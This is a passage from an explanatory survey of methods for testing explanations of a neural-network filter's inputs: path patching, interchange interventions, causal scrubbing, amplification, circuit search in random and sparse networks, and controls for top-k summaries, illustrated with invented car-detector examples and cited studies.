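The difference also matters when a channel reaches the filter by several routes. In the second section's simplified boundary detector, a fine-texture channel feeds two directional detectors, and its expanded weights cancel to zero. Path patching, which replaces a value on only one route, can still show that the channel influences the response and by which route. When the texture is 5 on the left and 0 on the right, the response is 5, and replacing the left-hand value with 0 on only the route through the first directional detector lowers the response to 0. When the texture is 5 on both sides, the response is 0, and the same replacement on only the route through the second detector raises it to 5.

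Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They treat the network as if each path had its own copy of the input, so that some copies can hold the original and others a counterfactual. Applied to a top-k summary, the named channels $T$ get their values from image $x$, and all the others get theirs from another image $x'$. If $f_T(x, x')$ is the resulting response, then

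$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f_T(x, x')|}{\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f(x')|}.$$

The score is 100% if the unnamed channels make no difference and 0% if the summary does no better than an empty list. It can also be negative. Suppose the named channels contribute 5 on $x$, the others contribute −4, and both contribute 0 on $x'$. The full pre-activation is then 1 on $x$ and 0 on $x'$, but the patched pre-activation is 5, so the score is −300%.

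With squared instead of absolute differences, the score can be read as a share of variance. In the third section's example, three large weights supply 3 of the 5.53 units of variance in a filter's pre-activation, and 253 small ones supply the rest. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent random images, the average squared error is $2 \times 2.53 = 5.06$, compared with $2 \times 5.53 = 11.06$ for an empty list. The score is therefore $1 - 5.06/11.06$, or 54%, which equals the large weights' share of the variance.

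Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a well-known short explanation of how a small language model continues a repeated phrase. According to this explanation, one attention head marks each word with the word before it, and later heads use these marks to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Keeping only the paths in this explanation scored 28.2%, where 0% means doing no better than disconnecting the later heads. Adding paths through other early heads raised the score to 48.6%. The explanation included real parts of the mechanism but left out most of the measured effect, and the same could easily happen with "windows above wheels".

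The score depends on the choice of counterfactual image $x'$. If every $x'$ is blank, the denominator measures how much the filter's response differs between ordinary photographs and a blank image. A summary could then score well just by getting the filter's usual activation level right. Photographs of other vehicles would make a harder test, because the summary would have to account for the differences between vehicles.

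### Interchange interventions

A list of channels doesn't specify how the filter combines them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) also test the combination in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They write the hypothesis as a small causal model, match its variables to places in the network, and make the same substitution in both. If the hypothesis is right, the network should then give the answer the causal model predicts.

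Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$ at some location and then adds $z$. If so, running the network on (1, 2, 3) but replacing the value at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6) should change the output from 6 to $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. The correct answer of 6 alone wouldn't show whether the network computed $x + y$ or where it stored the result.

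One hypothesis is that the car detector fires only if there are both windows above and wheels below. Another is that either is enough. The two hypotheses involve the same two channels, but an experimenter can test them by patching the wheel channel from a car into a picture of clear sky, which has neither windows nor wheels. The filter should fire if either feature is enough and stay off if it needs both. The invented filter's pre-activation rises only from −3 to −1, so it stays off and the first hypothesis is right. If the bias were −1 instead of −3, the pre-activation would rise from −1 to 1, and the second hypothesis would be right.

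If the predictions hold for every pair of inputs, the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network. The addition example has 1,000 possible inputs if each number is a single digit, so an experimenter could check all million pairs. With photographs, an experimenter can only report the share of sampled pairs for which the prediction held, and that share depends on the sample. Most random pairs of photographs contain neither cars nor windows, so a hypothesis that the filter never fires would score very well.

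Geiger and colleagues contrast their method with probing, which trains a separate program to read information out of a network's activations. Probing can find information that doesn't affect the output, but an interchange intervention succeeds only if it changes the output in the expected way. In their main experiment, they compared language models on a difficult test of logical inference. A BERT-based model reached 88% accuracy and partly followed the proposed logical structure, while a weaker model reached 46% and showed no sign of following it.

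The variable "wheel" may not correspond to a single channel. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later account of the theory, covers interventions on variables that are spread across several units, which it calls distributed interchange interventions. If one channel responds to tyres, another to rims and a third to hubs, patching only one may do little, while patching all three together gives the predicted result. The summary would then be right about wheels but wrong that any one of the channels is the wheel input.

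### Causal scrubbing

Patching usually makes one substitution at a time. Redwood Research's post *Causal Scrubbing* describes how to simultaneously make every substitution that a hypothesis permits. The hypothesis specifies which parts of the network matter and what feature of the input each one represents. If a part matters, its activation can be replaced with its activation on any input where that feature has the same value. Activations of the remaining parts can come from any input.

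Suppose the hypothesis is that the car detector depends only on whether there are windows above and wheels below. A single trial on a photograph of a car might go like this:

1. Take the window channel from a random image that also has windows above, such as a house.
2. Take the wheel channel from a random image that also has wheels below, such as a bicycle.
3. Take all the unnamed channels from one random image, such as a dog.
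4. Add up the contributions, apply the bias and the ReLU, and record the response.

If the hypothesis is right, the filter should respond about as it did to the car, although it now combines activations from a house, a bicycle and a dog. If the starting image has no wheels below, the wheel channel's activations must come from another image without wheels there. The experimenter repeats this for many starting images and random choices of replacements. If the hypothesis also describes how earlier channels produce the wheel channel, the experimenter applies the same procedure to those channels.

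This is a demanding test of a top-k summary, because it checks the labels as well as the omission of the other channels. If the size or colour of the wheels matters, replacing a car's wheel activations with a bicycle's will change the response. Comparing the result with a version that keeps the named channels' original values would show how much of the error comes from the labels.

Redwood Research prefers random values to zeros or averages because it wants to test whether a part's activations carry relevant information. Even if they carry none, the network may still rely on the activations staying in their usual range. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, discussed in the last section, treats the harm from inserting misleading values as a distortion of the measurement. For the inputs that a summary of a filter doesn't name, the two approaches differ mostly in how much error they assign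 to the same omission. In the 256-channel example, replacing the small channels with their averages gives a mean squared error of 2.53, and replacing them with values from a random image gives 5.06. Both errors would be zero if the small channels were really irrelevant.

A wrong or uninformative hypothesis can pass this test. Redwood Research notes that causal scrubbing checks only whether a part groups inputs as hypothesized. "Wheels are present" and "wheels are absent" divide images into the same two groups, so they permit the same replacements and get the same score. An interchange intervention could distinguish them if the causal model predicted the filter's response. A hypothesis can also pass by permitting almost no replacements, as when it includes all the channels and allows each to depend on every detail of the image.

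Redwood Research compares averages over many runs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If scrubbing raises the response by 3 on trucks and lowers it by 3 on equally common vans, the average stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about this. Taking the absolute difference for each image before averaging avoids the problem and gives an error of 3 in this example.

### Amplifying a channel

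Amplification multiplies a channel's activations by a factor $\alpha$ without changing the image. For a direct input, this changes the pre-activation by $(\alpha - 1)z_c$, so we can predict the effect exactly from the contribution. Doubling the wheel channel on a photograph of a car should raise the invented detector's pre-activation by 2. Doubling it on a photograph of a house should change nothing, because the wheel channel is inactive there.

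Amplifying a channel by a large factor is a poor test of sufficiency. If a filter's pre-activation is −1 and a minor channel contributes 0.05, multiplying that contribution by any factor above 21 turns the filter on, which is little evidence that the channel normally drives it. Patching has the advantage that the substituted value comes from a real image.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* used amplification to test filters in a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 224 filters in three layers and a test accuracy of 84.66%. The experimenters stored statistics about each filter in structured records called Manifestation Units, which a user can search in ordinary language. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, such as "dog to truck", they retrieved eight filters associated with the target class and multiplied these filters' outputs by 30, 50 or 70 on an image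 of the other class. A trial succeeded if the network's prediction switched to the target class and that class's probability rose by more than 0.1.

| Choice of filters | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Retrieved filters whose strongest class is the target | 76.3% |
| Filters selective for the target, even if another class is stronger | 58.9% |
| Random filters | 6.7% |

The gap between the top two rows illustrates how a short label that lists every class a filter responds to can mislead. One filter responded mainly to dogs and more weakly to cats. A search for "cat" filters could include it, and amplifying it could then raise the network's confidence that an image shows a dog, the opposite of the intended effect.

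The random control shows that multiplying eight arbitrary filters by a large factor rarely produces the target class. But in a wider set of trials, the method's success rate rose from 44% at a factor of 10 to around 80% at 70 and above. It also depended on the classes, with 78% success for turning vehicles into animals and 36% for the reverse. Such large factors probably produce activations that the later layers never received during training, so the experiment shows what the filters can make the network do, which may differ from what they do on ordinary images.

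The necessity test, described in the first section, used ordinary images. Removing the eight retrieved filters reduced accuracy from 100% to 61.7%. The gap between removing retrieved filters and removing random ones grew from 11.2 points for three filters to 34.7 for eight. The gap was only 4.7 points for deer, which had fewer and less distinct selective filters. This is reasonable evidence that the network uses the retrieved filters to recognise most of the classes.

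Both tests measured class predictions rather than what drives a filter, and the paper notes that it doesn't trace causal paths. To test a top-k summary this way, an experimenter would amplify or remove the filter's input channels and record its response. Random sets of channels with similar activity would make a fairer control than random sets of the same size, because multiplying an inactive channel by 70 leaves it inactive.

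### Why the effect of a patch depends on the other inputs

The car's wheel activations raise the invented detector's output by 1 in a picture of a house and by 0 in a picture of clear sky. The patch is the same, but only the house supplies the windows. Liu and colleagues use a toy model to work out what such dependence does to different measures. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and a hidden unit $c = ab$, which inhibits the output:

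$$d = a + b - ab.$$

Each input reaches $d$ directly and through $c$, so there are four paths. If each path gets its own copy of its input, the formula becomes $d = a_1 + b_1 - a_2 b_2$. We set $a = b = 1$, so $d = 1$, and patch paths with a baseline of zero. In the table, "remove one" means patching only the given path, and "keep one" means measuring the given path's effect after patching all the others.

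| Path | Remove one | Keep one | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ directly to $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ through $c$ | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $b$ through $c$ | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $b$ directly to $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Setting $a_2$ to zero makes the product zero if $b_2$ is still 1, but changes nothing if $b_2$ is already zero. Removing one path at a time therefore counts the inhibition twice, while keeping only one path at a time never counts it. Only the contributions add up to the actual output. Here they equal the paths' Shapley values, the averages introduced in the last section.

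That average can conceal a strong effect. With $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, the output is 3. The direct path from $a$ contributes −1 and the path through $c$ contributes 1, for a total of zero. Yet setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 2. If $b$ is zero instead of 2, the same change raises the output from −1 to 0. Someone who looked only at the total contribution would wrongly call $a$ irrelevant.

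A filter's direct inputs don't interact like this before the ReLU, since the pre-activation is a sum. Interactions arise at the ReLU and between earlier channels. To see how much context matters in a trained network, Liu and colleagues took the 100 strongest paths through one neuron of a digit classifier and patched each path in 3,001 contexts, each with a different combination of other neurons set to their baseline values. The paths' contributions stayed close to the effects of patching them one at a time in the otherwise intact network. The gap between these two measures was much smaller than many of the differences between contexts. So contributions may be a good way to find promising paths, but we can't tell from a single patch how a path behaves when the rest of the image changes.

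### Comparing the methods

The four approaches to a filter's inputs differ in what they require and in how they typically go wrong:

| Method | Question answered | Data needed | Cost for direct inputs | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ranking | Which kernels are largest? | Weights only | Almost none | Ranks a channel highly although it is nearly always quiet |
| Contribution scores | How much does each channel add on these images? | Weights and a set of images | One run per image | Credits a channel that is equally active on every image |
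| Ablation | Does the response survive without these channels? | Images and a replacement value | One run per image, then addition | Misses channels that can stand in for each other, or shifts the threshold |
| Substitution | Does the response change as the label predicts? | Labelled donors and receivers, and a stated prediction | One run per image, then addition | Credits the label with another difference between the two images |

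Across several layers, ablation and patching need a new run for every set of units and every image. *Unboxing the Black Box* explains that attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the individual patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. Like other gradient scores, this estimate can fail at a ReLU. If the experimenter takes the gradient on the house image, where the car detector is off, the estimated effect of adding wheels is zero, even though the actual patch turns the filter on.

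Even for direct inputs, the methods can disagree about which channel is most important. Here are three invented inputs to a 1×1 filter, with all effects measured before the ReLU:

| Channel | Weight | Activation in receiver | Activation in donor | Contribution in receiver | Effect of setting to zero | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
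| Wheel | 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The quiet channel has the largest weight. The constant channel has the largest contribution, and removing it disrupts the filter most. The wheel channel alone accounts for the difference between the two images. The patching column is the relevant test of "windows above wheels" as an explanation of why the filter responds to cars and not houses. Someone choosing channels to delete without disturbing the filter would need the ablation column.

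Contribution and ablation can also disagree after the ReLU. In the last section, two inhibiting channels each contributed −1 but seemed unimportant when removed one at a time.

In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves a general version of the disagreement between patching and ablation for an idealised network. A patch measures the difference between a component's values in the donor and the receiver, while ablation measures its level in the receiver. Either can be large when the other is small. In a simple case of his construction, two components each add −0.5 to a decision score in the receiver and 1 in the donor. The receiver's score is −1, and the decision changes if the score rises above zero. Patching either component raises the score to 0.5 and changes the decision, which on its own would suggest that each component controls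 the decision. Setting either to zero raises the score only to −0.5 and leaves the decision unchanged, which on its own would suggest that neither component controls it.

A channel can't be negative after a ReLU, but a negative weight can make its contribution negative, so the same pattern can occur in a filter. Replacing a channel with its average instead of zero makes ablation more like patching, because the effect then depends on how much the receiver differs from a typical image. The constant channel in the table would have no effect under either mean ablation or patching.

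## When a small circuit passes the test but misdescribes the network

Ablation and patching start with a list of channels someone has proposed. A program can also search for the list, trying different sets of units until one scores well on the test. A good score is then weaker evidence, because the program chose the set for its score.

Here is an invented car detector with a bias of −1:

| Input channel | Contribution on a car | Contribution on a cat |
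|---|---|---|
| Windows | 3 | 0 |
| Wheels | 3 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | 2 |
| Whiskers | 0 | −4 |

The full filter outputs 5 for the car and 0 for the cat. With only the fur channel left, it outputs 0 for the car and 1 for the cat. A search for inputs that detect cats would therefore find the fur channel, although the full filter doesn't respond to this cat.

A search can also find a set of inputs that passes the test by luck. A filter with 20 input channels has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sets of inputs. Suppose a test uses ten images and checks only whether the filter fires, and each set has an even chance of being right about each image. About 1,000 sets will then pass. With 200 input channels and 100 images, about $10^{30}$ sets would pass.

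### Working subnetworks in untrained networks

A large enough search can find a working circuit even in a network that has learned nothing. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, used nearly the same pruning procedure as Gonon and colleagues, but reset the surviving weights to their initial values and did not retrain them. An untrained network classifies about 10% of handwritten digits correctly, which is chance, and deleting random weights doesn't help. Keeping only the weights that training would later make largest raised accuracy to nearly 40%, even though training had determined only which weights to delete.

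The researchers then kept only large weights whose sign would stay the same during training. They also tried learning the choice directly, by gradient descent on which weights to keep, without changing any weight's value. The table shows the results for a fully connected network on digits and a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights that training makes large without changing their sign | 79.3% | 24.0% |
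| Learn which weights to keep | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| The same, with each layer's kept weights scaled up to compensate for the deletions | 97.8% | 76.3% |
| Train all the weights normally | 97.7% | 78.3% |

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave every weight in a random network a score, kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer, and used gradients to improve the scores. In a Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with about as many weights. All the random weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign, so ranking them by size could not have found this subnetwork.

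They explain the result by the number of subsets. If each subset has a tiny chance $q$ of being good enough, the chance that none of $S$ subsets is good enough is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as $S$ grows. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Accuracy was best when they kept 30% to 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible subsets. Wider networks also did better with the same number of kept weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found similar subnetworks for translating text.

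The full random network classifies images no better than chance, so nothing it does can explain the subnetwork's accuracy. A small circuit's success at a task is therefore weak evidence that the full network does the task the same way. Comparing the circuit's responses with the full network's is a better test, but a circuit can match those responses and still work differently.

### Units that wake up

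Suppose a network's output is $c + h$, where $h = \max(0, a - b)$. Compare the full network with a circuit that lacks $b$ and $c$:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Without $b$ and $c$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The circuit gives exactly the right output, but all of it comes through $h$, which was inactive in the full network because $b$ suppressed it. On an image where $a$ is 0 and the other inputs are the same, the full network still outputs 3 and the circuit outputs 0.

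Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, looked for this problem in VGG-16. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they used several methods to choose the 10% of units that should preserve the network's response. They designed one method to show how severe the problem can be. It repeatedly deletes the least important unit that has some effect, so it spares the inactive ones. About 69% of the units it kept had been inactive on that image in the full network. For a published method that learns a gate for each unit, the share was about 8% when every gate started at 1, and higher when the gates started at random values.

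Khakzar and colleagues recommend ranking units by their contributions in the intact network. This gives any unit with zero activation a score of zero, so the absence of inactive units from the selection is not evidence that the ranking is right. In a more informative check, the researchers generated an image that strongly excited the network while only 2% of its units were available. The image showed the figs from the original photograph when the units were chosen by contribution, but looked like noise with most of the other methods. The researchers judged these results by eye.

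An inactive unit may still be relevant. The whiskers channel above is inactive on the car, which is part of why the filter fires. Replacing its activation with the channel's average, rather than zero, would reveal this.

### How much this threatens a top-k summary

A top-k summary is much less exposed to these problems, because nobody searches for the set that gives the best result. For a given norm, a filter with 200 input channels has only 200 top-k summaries, one for each length. Any of them is very unlikely to pass a test with 100 images by luck.

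Removing a kernel that feeds directly into the filter also can't activate another input channel. The circuits that Hamblin and colleagues extracted are at greater risk of this because they also lack kernels in earlier layers. Ranking the kernels and comparing the circuit's response with the filter's original response reduces the risk, but a high correlation wouldn't reveal whether the response now depends on a different path through the network.

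The experiments on digits give some support to ranking weights by size. The positions of the largest trained weights were enough to raise an untrained network's accuracy well above chance. Adding a condition on the weights' signs doubled that accuracy, which is another reason for a summary to report signs.

A researcher can select a favorable result without meaning to. Trying three norms, 20 summary lengths and four replacement values gives 240 versions of a test, and reporting only the best one makes a summary look better than it is. Choosing the most readable filter out of several hundred has a larger effect, because that filter may be simpler than most. The car detector, for example, became well known because it makes a good illustration, so it may not be typical.

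### Training networks to have few weights

If the many small weights cause the problem, one could try to build networks without them. If a filter had only five nonzero kernels, a top-5 summary would include all of them.

In 2020, experimenters pruned a small digit classifier to 539 weights, 2% of the original number, and drew every remaining calculation in a diagram. The network still classified 90.5% of digits correctly, but the diagram had 963 points and 1,173 connections and was hard to follow. They then left the first layer unpruned and drew its weights as pictures. This version was easier to read even though it kept 95% of the weights, so the number of weights was a poor guide to how understandable the network was.

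*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models that were kept sparse throughout training. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they used an algorithm to learn which units to keep, holding the others at their average values. At the same accuracy, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

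The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the 32 outside the circuit may matter on other inputs. A description that is complete for one task may therefore cover only part of what drives a unit.

The best evidence for these circuits is a correct prediction about the full model. One circuit appeared to measure how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. When the researchers gave the unpruned model long lists, it made these mistakes. This is much stronger evidence than showing that the circuit does the task, because the program that chose the units was not designed to reproduce those errors.

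The method requires a lot of compute, and the researchers doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They have also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

### Small circuits with the wrong mechanism

Although these networks are sparse, a program still searches for the units to keep. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, warns that circuits found this way can follow rules that the full model doesn't use, citing a replication of the work on sparse language models. The replication used three language tasks, and in most cases it also found smaller circuits in sparse models. But the circuits failed several closer checks:

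- A nonsense task: the experimenter looked for a circuit that follows a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", where the correct words would be "he" and "she". About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about ten.
- Changed roles: one unit was active for male names in the full model, but in the circuit it had negative activations for female names.
- Failure on new sentences: the experimenter ran the search 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the successful circuits then got nearly every sentence with two names of the same gender wrong, although the full model handled most of these correctly.

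Finding a circuit for the nonsense task in a language model is like finding a cat detector inside a car detector. The nonsense task took three times as many units as the real one, which is mildly reassuring. The replication also set removed units to zero, while the original work replaced them with averages. The experimenter chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones. These results are therefore evidence against the search and the way it replaces units, but they don't show whether sparse training makes a network easier to understand.

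Language models rescale activations at each layer, which also helped some of the small circuits. When most units are removed, the rescaling amplifies the remaining ones, so a few units can have the effect of many. Batch normalisation doesn't do this in a trained image classifier, because it uses means and variances stored during training.

In a discussion of the replication, one reader objected that a search through enough random structures will always find one that works, and that this doesn't make real structures uninformative. That is true, but it means that good performance alone can't distinguish real structures from random ones. Another reader had seen similar failures with a different method. When a program can remove many units, it can choose ones whose effects cancel to give the right answer. This reader suggested removing random subsets of the omitted units, or subsets that an opposing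 program picks to do the most damage.

### Sparse weights without simpler circuits

Zhang tested whether pruning an ordinary image classifier, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, makes its circuits simpler. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights, mostly choosing them by a score that multiplies a weight's size by the activation of its input, and then retrained the model. For each of 100 classes, a program looked for a small set of units that reproduced the model's own decisions about that class when the other units were held at their averages.

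Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them, but it didn't shrink the circuits. The circuits contained 15.0% of the units in the original model, or about 11,000, and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned models. The pruned models' circuits had far fewer weights, but so did the rest of the network. Pruning by size alone enlarged the circuits more than pruning by size and activation, which fits the third section's argument that activations carry information that weights lack.

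Individual units also became less specific to a class, but this also happened when Zhang retrained the model without pruning it, so pruning may not be the cause. The slight growth of the circuits is uncertain too. When Zhang replaced removed units with their values on other images instead of averages, one of the two pruned models tested no longer had clearly larger circuits than the original.

The contrast with the sparse language models may arise because, as Zhang suggests, a network trained with few weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that already exists. This remains a hypothesis, because the two studies also used different kinds of model and task.

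Pruning single weights may not shorten a list of input channels much. If a program deletes 70% of weights at random, a 3×3 kernel has a $0.7^9$, or about 4%, chance of losing all nine. A filter with 200 input channels would still use about 192 of them. Real pruning isn't random and would probably remove more whole kernels, but the remaining list could still be far too long to read.

Zhang's study also shows how to gain more confidence in a circuit found by search. Zhang pruned the model without retraining it, which damaged its recognition of many classes, and then restored only the deleted weights in a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights from elsewhere undid at most 42%. The search had not used this test, so the result is good evidence that the circuits contain much of what the model depends on to recognize each class.

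### When several circuits fit equally well

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers with three units each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as logical steps such as AND and OR.

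Larger networks had more interpretations, and training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but no network in the study had just one. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

Some of these circuits probably differ only in a connection that hardly matters. The tests also checked only whether the answer was right, which is easier than matching a filter's response closely. Still, the same thing can happen with a filter. Suppose windows, tyres and rims each contribute 1 when present, and the bias is −1.5:

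| Image | Full filter | Windows and tyres | Windows and rims | Tyres and rims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| House | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car with its rims covered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three lists correctly predict whether the filter fires on cars and houses, but the bicycle and the covered rims show that none of the lists is sufficient. A ranking by weight would always give one list simply because it is a ranking, and it would not show that other lists fit the same images equally well.

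Another toy study tried to distinguish between two rival circuits that matched a small network equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. When the experimenters changed units that the circuit and the network shared, one circuit followed the network's changes slightly more closely. When they changed units outside the circuits, both circuits passed if the new values were in the usual range. Setting those units to more extreme values changed the network's behaviour in ways that neither circuit predicted.

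Only changing the omitted channels can show how much a list of a filter's direct inputs leaves out. Changing a listed channel shifts the full pre-activation and the pre-activation computed from the list by exactly the same amount, so it can't distinguish between rival lists that both include that channel. The new values for the omitted channels have to be realistic, because any omitted channel with a nonzero kernel can alter the response if its activation is pushed far enough.

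### Controls for a filter summary

These failures suggest four controls for a top-k summary, each based on the filter's own response:

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Random lists of equal length | Any few channels would have done as well |
| New images, including unusual combinations of parts | The list works only on the images used to choose or adjust it |
| A filter with random weights | The method gives good results even when there is nothing to find |
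| Varied values in the omitted channels | The omitted channels matter, but their effects happen to cancel |

Beating a random list of channels is too easy a test on its own. In a 1×1 filter with 200 independent input channels that vary equally, five random channels account for 2.5% of the output variance on average. If the filter's weights are random draws from a bell curve, the five largest account for about 17%, so a top-5 summary does almost seven times better than chance even though the filter has learned nothing. In the second section's example, with five weights of 1 and 195 of 0.05, the top five account for 91%, which random weights would hardly ever produce.

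One control is to give some filters random weights while leaving the earlier layers unchanged, so that the input channels still respond to features such as fur and wheels. People can then describe real and random filters from the input channels with the largest weights, without knowing which filters are which. If their descriptions of the random filters are just as convincing, then sounding convincing is no evidence that a description is faithful.

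The choice of $k$ and any correction to the bias may be fitted to images, even though the ranking by weight is not, so the new images should not be used to make those choices. They should also include cars with covered wheels, houses and bicycles, because ordinary photographs of cars nearly always show all the parts together.

The experimenter can vary the omitted channels by giving them values from other images, and can also replace only some of them at a time. Choosing the most damaging subset makes the test harsher, but it can be unfair. Suppose 195 omitted channels each contribute 0.05 more or less than their average, independently and at random. Replacing all of them with their averages changes the pre-activation by about 0.7. A program that picks a new subset for every image can replace only the above-average channels and lower the pre-activation by about 4.9, even though each channel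 adds only a little noise. The reader who proposed this kind of test therefore makes the program pick one subset for a whole batch of images. On a large batch, the random changes would again mostly cancel, but an omitted group of channels that consistently drives the filter would still be detected.
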